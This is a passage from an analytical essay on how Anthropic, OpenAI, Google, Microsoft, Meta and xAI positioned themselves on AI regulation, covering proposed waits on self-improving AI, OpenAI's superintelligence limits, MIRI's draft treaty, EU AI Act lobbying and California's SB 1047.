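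Yet the wait would not outlaw full RSI. After 90 days, a company could hand the whole task to its new model unless the agency extended the wait or blocked the work under another principle. Representative Ro Khanna had already asked for more in September, telling Amodei that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI", as quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). If Khanna meant every use of AI to improve AI, a ban would stop even the mundane jobs, so someone would have to decide which uses to prohibit. Amodei's wait avoids that problem because it restricts only when a model can do such work.

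Lifland, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. He assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. The delay is short partly because a company could presumably keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

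Anthropic also adopted a shorter wait of its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company might lengthen the wait over time. Lifland expected the 14-day wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. By his estimate, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the delay.

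Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He supposed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days. The gap is consistent with a company that fears holding back alone, but a company that simply disliked long waits might also choose a short wait for itself and leave the longer one to Congress.

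### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers make it "perfectly aligned", because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second does not go as far, at least in its wording. It is a conditional block, under which developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

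Such a limit looks like a prohibition, because safeguards alone would not seem to lift it. But OpenAI said the limits could evolve as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable, so they would depend on whose confidence counts. OpenAI wrote that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it did not name a law, a regulator or an international authority to decide this or enforce the decision. In this respect the statement is weaker than the 2023 proposal, which included an agency with inspectors.

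OpenAI did say how it would measure capability. It favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the product of those probabilities is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

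A published number would be harder to fudge than a general claim that a model is not yet dangerous, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures over time. But perplexity would make an awkward legal threshold. It depends on which text the tester chooses and how the model splits text into pieces, so a law would have to specify both. A company can also make a model much better at tasks, through later stages of training or better tools, without lowering its perplexity, so OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to detect those gains.

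OpenAI has not proposed a figure for even the first threshold. It said that the test for passing it should focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. It also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is the strongest sentence in the statement, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether building superintelligence would mean surrendering that control. The November principles also name no regulator or penalty, so a legislator who wanted to turn them into law would have to supply both, along with the figure. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in September suggests that leaving out a regulator doesn't necessarily mean it opposes having one.

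### Whether audits and evaluators would have force

A right to inspect is useful only if the findings have consequences. thezvi supported Amodei's call for risk assessments but did not see how a law could specify them in a way that would stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He thought Anthropic had already shown how companies might respond when it wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework it actually used.

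Mowshowitz had a similar worry about testing. The leading companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, so requiring this might change little. He said audits would also need "teeth", and he asked Anthropic to explain how to provide them.

Amodei's second principle would let the government block a model, but would not require it to block one that fails a test. If officials can weigh a bad result against other interests, a company may hope to persuade them to allow the release. A rule that automatically stopped the release after a failed test would be stronger, although a badly designed test would then stop safe models too. Lifland accepted that officials would have to make contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak, but he preferred this to letting companies judge themselves. To slow the field, however, he preferred capping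 the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could enforce without first agreeing on whether a model was safe.

A block also requires that the company be able to turn the model off. In September, Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could do this "now and in the future". Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill in July that would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down.

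Lawsuits can supply some of the force that the proposals lack. In the November essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. This counts against the view that he wants rules that burden rivals. However, he would limit liability to companies that fail to take reasonable care, while Khanna also wanted criminal penalties.

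### The ban bill and the draft treaty

President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The companies' own proposals would not do this, because a developer that passed its tests and waited its turn could continue its work. A ban on superintelligence might come much closer to bankrupting them, since investors value these companies partly for systems they have not yet built.

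According to the summary that WLRN quotes, Sanders and Casar's bill would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". OpenAI's 2023 proposal defined superintelligence as far more capable than AGI. A system that only matched people would meet the bill's definition of superintelligence but not OpenAI's, so the bill would forbid the AGI that OpenAI was founded to build. It would probably also forbid the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei expects within a few years.

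The bill's threshold would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms people at some intellectual tasks and not at others, so a court would need to know how many tasks a system must match people on. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by training and testing it, and by then they might already have broken the law. The bill's other test, whether a system could dominate people or overthrow the US government, describes the danger more clearly but is even harder to check safely.

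MIRI's researchers avoided this problem by basing their limits on computing power, which a developer can calculate before training begins. Their draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of smaller ones down to 10²² FLOP. Anthropic's framework begins to apply at ten times the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty would forbid any new training run large enough for the framework to cover. People could keep using existing AI. To detect cheating, the parties would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also forbid some research, because better methods could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power.

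The treaty's halt is meant to last only until development can safely resume, so in form it is closer to Amodei's fifth principle than to Sanders and Casar's bill. But while experts disagree about safety, the treaty would bar anyone from training a larger model until the parties agreed to allow it, whereas Amodei's plan would let most development continue while companies and regulators examined each new model.

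### Why the companies reject a ban

In his November essay, Amodei argued against stopping or pausing AI because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Earlier in 2026 he had argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because powerful AI is too simple to build and authoritarian countries would keep going. By the autumn he accepted slowing down but still rejected stopping.

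OpenAI's reasons are similar. It considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI because doing so speeds up science, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens national security, including defence against cyberattacks. It also thinks competition gives people choices and prevents a concentration of power.

The danger from authoritarian states is a good argument against a pause by one country, but not against a treaty that includes China and lets each side verify the other's compliance. Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question matters because Constantin had described Amodei in July as having urged a coordinated pause. If Amodei would still oppose a pause under those conditions, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety, and Mowshowitz found no explanation for that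 confidence in the essay.

Lifland's proposal tries to take the danger from China seriously. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was committed, and would try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He cited the MIRI researchers' agreement as one possible model. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei's November essay rarely mentions international coordination, and Lifland took this to mean that Amodei thought a domestic slowdown could probably reduce the risk enough.

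## What the companies asked for in European Union law

The companies' 2026 proposals mostly concerned laws that did not yet exist. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, was introduced as a bill in April 2021, so the companies' requests in Brussels show which duties they resisted when a legislature was close to imposing them.

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows "high risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, but only if the provider manages the system's risks, controls the quality of its training data, keeps technical records and makes human oversight possible. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements, before it reaches the market. Chatbots and deepfakes need little more than a label, and the Act adds no new duties for most other software. These categories suit a program built to rank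 job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single use. If the law had classed GPT-3 as high risk, OpenAI would have had to meet all these requirements for the model itself, even if most customers only used it to summarise documents.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose systems. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) quotes minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define them "as only high-risk use is regulated". In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of national governments, proposed including them.

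### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo obtained, they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. A Commission source told him that the employees did not describe what good regulation should look like.

Their seven-page white paper, which went to Commission and Council officials that September, was more specific. In it, OpenAI asked for five changes.

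- The draft exempted a general-purpose provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI wanted to replace that exception. A provider would keep the exemption if it ruled out those uses, checked periodically for possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
- A draft report in the European Parliament would have classed systems as high risk if they produced text that could pass as human-written, or convincing fake recordings of real people. OpenAI wanted to drop this clause and rely on the Act's lighter duty to label such content.
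- A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety that were unlikely to harm anyone. If harm did appear, the provider would undo the change and have it assessed before trying again.
- The high-risk categories for employment and education were broad enough to cover an AI that drafts job descriptions or exam questions. OpenAI wanted to limit them to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them.
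- OpenAI wanted a quick way to add uses to the high-risk list and remove them, and welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission delete entries.

Some of these objections were sound. Under the draft exemption, a provider that searched for ways to misuse its model would probably find some, and would then lose the exemption because it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. A provider that never looked would be more likely to keep the exemption. OpenAI accepted that an AI system should count as high risk if an employer relied on it to choose whom to hire.

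Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the white paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate", and that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse to have them made the legal minimum. I think this is only half right, because OpenAI did offer to write its misuse checks into the law, though it did so to avoid heavier duties. It said it already took such measures, so its version would have required little change, and no outsider would have had to approve the measures in advance.

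### Google's and Microsoft's argument about who should carry the duties

Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever deploys a model for a risky use. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk" in a July 2022 paper. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter that year saying the AI Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

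Suppose a ten-person firm uses a large company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The large company may not know about the tool and cannot test it on the firm's applicants. But the firm did not choose the model's training data, cannot inspect it, and may be unable to correct a bias that came from it. Each has information the other needs, so there is a good case for splitting the duties between them.

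OpenAI's white paper also weakens the claim that developers cannot know how customers use their models. According to the paper, customers reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's own servers, which let the company review new customers, monitor them and block repeated abuse. A developer that lets anyone download its model has much less control.

Putting the duties on deployers would also have burdened smaller companies. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who led the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The alliance advised its members not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms. This fits the view that large companies want rules that burden others, though the smaller companies were mostly customers of Google and Microsoft, not rivals.

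Microsoft resisted duties for developers in an EU bill that was well advanced. Its position had changed a good deal by May 2023, when it asked for licences for developers of highly capable models. The two positions are compatible if only a few future models are dangerous enough to need a licence, but the licences were a stricter requirement, proposed where no bill existed.

### What changed, and how much of it OpenAI caused

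On 14 June 2023, Parliament approved its version of the Act. This was its position for negotiations with the Council, although TIME called it the final text. The EU adopted the law in 2024. According to Perrigo, the June text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It created a separate class of "foundation models", whose providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. It also dropped the clause on text that seems human-written. Leufer said that a new exemption for systems with no material impact on decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

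The table compares OpenAI's requests with the adopted Act.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Keep careful general-purpose providers out of the high-risk class | Gives general-purpose models their own duties, separate from the high-risk rules |
| Drop the clause on human-seeming content | Has no such clause, but requires providers to mark generated content |
| Exempt safety updates from a new assessment | Has no general exemption for them, but exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment |
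| Limit the employment and education categories | Exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the list | Allows this under certain conditions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That is largely true, but it does not show that OpenAI's lobbying was the reason. The Czech government had proposed the last change before OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI sent its white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the clause on human-seeming text was in a parliamentary draft. Five months later, Schyns reported that Parliament was still moving towards classing such systems as high risk.

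Many others wanted the same main change. In September 2022 the software industry association BSA published *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* with several other business groups. The US government also warned that high-risk duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Google had the most, with 28, while Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. OpenAI was not among the ten organizations with the most meetings. These counts are incomplete because most members could choose whether to report their meetings.

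ChatGPT may have influenced the law more than the companies' requests did. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. That surprise could explain why Parliament wrote new duties for foundation models, despite opposition in the letter that Microsoft co-signed. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category for foundation models. The industry as a whole probably helped to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class, but the law still covers them, and nobody has shown that any change depended on OpenAI.

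The adopted Act also puts extra duties on the most capable models, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold that Anthropic later chose for its American framework. France, Germany and Italy, supported by the French developer Mistral, campaigned at a late stage to leave such models to self-regulation, but the duties remained in the Act.

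### Altman's threat to leave, and the charge of double-dealing

On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI proposed its international agency, Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" if it could not (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He called the law "not inherently flawed" and objected mainly to its high-risk designation, which he feared might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE 2023).

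On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". That week he had also told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", as DW (2023) reported. He may have meant his earlier remark about leaving as a statement about technical limits, as he said at the time, but legislators were still negotiating the draft and could hardly ignore it.

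The white paper predates OpenAI's IAEA proposal by eight months, so it does not show that the company was telling the public one thing and officials another at the same time. The TIME documents describe a meeting on 31 March 2023 at which OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features, and Perrigo does not report that the company asked for a weaker law there. Altman made his criticism publicly that May. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its comments in 2022, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

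In 2022 OpenAI argued that GPT-3 should not carry high-risk duties, and in 2023 that GPT-4 was too weak to need supervision by the agency it was proposing. In both cases, the strictest rules would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling. OpenAI may have honestly judged those products to be fairly safe, but a company that simply disliked regulation would have sought the same exemptions.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

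The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission published a Code of Practice that July to explain how providers could meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google, despite signing, warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

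Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it considered the code too restrictive, and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Meta's leaders had not been among those proposing an international authority in 2023, so its refusal was less inconsistent than one from a company whose leaders had.

The signatures are only modest evidence of support for binding rules. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show this some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. For a company that already has to obey the law, signing may just be the easiest way to comply. xAI's signature is perhaps more informative, because the company accepted the chapter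 on catastrophic risks but rejected the ones with more immediate burdens.

The companies had also lobbied over what the code would contain. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared that the Commission would weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that a later investigation by two campaign groups found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. The companies' signatures therefore show that they found the final version acceptable, but not that they would have accepted a stricter one.

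### The Digital Omnibus and the money behind EU lobbying

The Commission then proposed delaying parts of the Act as business groups pressed for a pause, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The delays were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part of the package took effect in July 2026 and moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

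There is little evidence of what each developer asked for. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the Commission's proposal, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned that the Act defined "high-risk" AI too broadly. Google made a similar complaint in 2022. The delay gave both companies some of what they wanted. It would be unfair to assume that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or xAI made the same request.

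Several campaign groups claimed that the Commission had adopted the large technology companies' lobbying messages when it reopened the Act and other digital laws. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond. Similar wording can show whose arguments were circulating, but the Commission was independently worried about Europe falling behind the United States, which gave it reason to ease the rules.

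The delay in the Omnibus mainly helped companies that build or sell systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It did not apply to the duties that matter most to frontier developers, those on general-purpose models. Frontier developers still benefit because their business customers have longer to prepare, but much less than they would have from a delay to their own duties.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. This figure does not show who was responsible, because it covers every technology law, including those on competition and online content, and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

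### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

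That last power resembles the one Anthropic wanted Congress to create in June 2026. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which company leaders had warned about. Companies can therefore no longer object that the Act covers only lesser harms, whatever they thought of the 2022 draft.

OpenAI has responded publicly by complying. On its help page, *EU AI Act*, the company publishes summaries of the content it used for training, as the Act requires, and tells customers which practices the law prohibits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. How fully they answer will be better evidence of their support for outside oversight than their signatures on the code, because an honest answer could expose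 them to a fine. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have not yet faced a comparable public test under these powers.

### Whether the companies opposed the bans

Nearly all of the developers' recorded objections to the Act were about duties on their own models. Google's paper and the letter that Microsoft co-signed criticised high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, and Altman criticised the same duties in London. OpenAI's white paper does not criticise any of the Act's bans.

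But most of the bans would have had little effect on these companies' business. They did not sell social scoring systems, and the ban on live facial recognition in public places applied to the police. The ban on harmful manipulation was more relevant to them, since a chatbot can manipulate people and Altman had told senators that this worried him. OpenAI did not object to that ban, but it said it was commenting only on issues it knew particularly well, so its silence may not indicate support.

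Google may have weakened the bans indirectly. In 2022 the Council narrowed the definition of an AI system, a change that Google had long argued for, according to critics cited by Schyns. Neither the bans nor the duties apply to systems outside the definition. However, the change was meant to exclude simpler software, and it did not exempt large language models.

A newer ban affects one frontier developer, xAI, more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has forbidden AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In January the Commission had opened an investigation, under a different law, into Musk's social network X after such images made with xAI's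 Grok appeared there. Hardly any company would have defended these images in public, so the ban is a poor test of companies' attitudes to bans in general.

The Act bans only certain uses and outputs of AI systems. None of these bans would stop a company from training a more capable model, so the companies never had to show in Brussels whether they would accept a ban on such training.

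## What the companies did about state and federal bills in the United States

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill came closer than EU legislation to testing whether developers would accept such a ban. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

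### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would take on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

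The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

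The developer's duties followed the life of a model.

- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.
- Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
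- After release, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The ban was one sentence long. It blocked releases under certain conditions, but no authority had to approve a release in advance. The developer would judge the risk first, and the attorney general could ask a court to intervene if he disagreed. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models, so a careless developer might look normal if the whole industry was careless.

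The ban was broad in that it also covered a company's own use of a model, except to train or evaluate that model or to comply with the law. It would apparently have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model for AI research, a risk that Anthropic asked Congress to address in 2026. Its threshold was also lower than that of the draft bill Anthropic circulated that October, which required an imminent danger.

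Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $500 million on that computing power would have risked a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one. But these fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company failed to publish its protocol without causing such harm or threat, the attorney general could seek a court order but not one of these fines.

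### Why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear threats, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It also said that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California.

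Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols. It did not explain what was wrong with the ban, the audits or the shutdown requirement.

The bill also addressed much of OpenAI's concern about federal authority. It would not have applied where federal law preempted it by barring states from making or enforcing their own rules. It would have required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it made an exception where its duties conflicted with a federal contract. Congress could therefore have replaced SB 1047 by passing its own law, so the main disagreement was over whether California should regulate in the meantime.

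OpenAI's warning about companies leaving resembled Altman's remark about Europe the year before. Wiener had heard similar warnings when California passed its privacy law in 2018. "We passed it. That did not happen," he told start-up founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. A Reuters report in ThePrint attributed a similar claim to Meta. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup counted the company among the large ones opposing the bill. A year earlier, Microsoft had asked for a federal licensing regime, which was stricter than the bill.

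In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. There were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. He also thought it placed unrealistic obligations on developers that let anyone download their models, as Meta did.

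The point about benchmarks was fair, since the science of testing for catastrophic risks was young. But agreed benchmarks matter less when a bill lets each developer choose its own tests than when it sets a passing score. The point about open models was harder to answer. The final bill required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable copies others had downloaded. However, the ban also covered modified copies, so Meta would have had to consider what people might do after removing a model's safeguards. This would have burdened Meta more than OpenAI because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, which is also the best reason to require more caution before releasing one.

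More than 130 start-up founders signed another letter against the bill, though the $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. They worried partly that the bill would discourage larger companies from releasing the free models that start-ups build on. Their letter also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, based on a provision that punished lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

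The opponents said little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, told The Markup that in 2022 he witnessed Microsoft deploy an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He said the bill would have prevented this breach or led someone to report it promptly. Wiener's argument for compulsory rules was more general: "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years".

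Not all the developers that the bill would have covered opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said publicly in August 2024 that California should probably pass it.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) first set out its position on 23 July, in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. It did not support the bill as written, but promised to do so if lawmakers made all the changes it wanted. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

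Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a single product launch still revealed many ambiguities.

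It proposed instead that developers be required to publish a safety protocol, with each company deciding what to put in its own. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, failed to follow the one it had or misrepresented it, or if there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to the public. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if flaws in its protocol had contributed materially to the harm, even if somebody else had misused the model.

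Liability of this kind could be very expensive for Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to avoid costs would have been very unlikely to volunteer for it. But Anthropic was also asking California to give up some of its power to prevent harm in exchange for more power to punish companies after harm occurred.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm occurs | Limits the main fines to actual harm or imminent threats, but lets the attorney general seek court orders for any violation |
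| Make the quality of the safety protocol a factor in liability | Does so |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Does so, but creates a Board of Frontier Models and gives another agency some of the division's powers |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Drops it |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Keeps it |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report lies or breaches of the protocol | Keeps the broader protection, and covers contractors |
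| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Keeps the limit of 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all clause on other critical harms | Keeps it |

Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as roughly halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that state rules for auditors might distract them from core safety questions.

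Anthropic's support was cautious, and it never asked Newsom to sign the bill. But it told him the bill was probably worth having, even though the bill still contained a ban on unsafe release, annual audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut models down. Anthropic could have cited the changes it didn't get as a reason to oppose the bill or say nothing.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic accepted that national-security risks "might be best handled at the federal level". But it thought these risks could become serious within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress had indeed not passed a frontier safety law by the end of November 2026.

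Anthropic's position on when the government should be able to stop a model before any harm had occurred hardly changed. In July 2024 it wanted to limit the state's power to do this to cases of "imminent, catastrophic" risk. Its draft federal bill of October 2026 again required an imminent danger. In between, Amodei publicly called for the government to be able to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk, which is a much broader test. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had "long advocated for risk assessment requirements" on models that companies sell. That is accurate if it means making developers publish an assessment plan, but in 2024 Anthropic did not want the state to decide whether the plan was good enough.

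### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to its threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting.

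The first objection would support a broader law, while the second resembles Google's and Microsoft's argument in Brussels that rules should depend on how people use a model. But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national-security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

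The companies got the result they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation in Congress had also urged Newsom to veto the bill, and prominent researchers were divided. Any of them may have persuaded him, or he may have feared losing an industry in which, as he noted, California had 32 of the world's 50 leading companies.

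### Whether OpenAI wanted federal rules instead

If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal regulation, it should have been asking Congress for similarly strong rules. In its letter, it named three federal bills it had endorsed, none of which would have required a developer to test a model or hold it back. One would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have given researchers better access to computing power and data, and the third would have funded AI education.

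OpenAI also pointed to President Biden's executive order, which it said it had "signed on to" and described as including voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and OpenAI seems to have confused the October 2023 order with the voluntary commitments of that July. The order's reporting duties were the only binding part of the federal alternative OpenAI described, and they ended five months after the letter.

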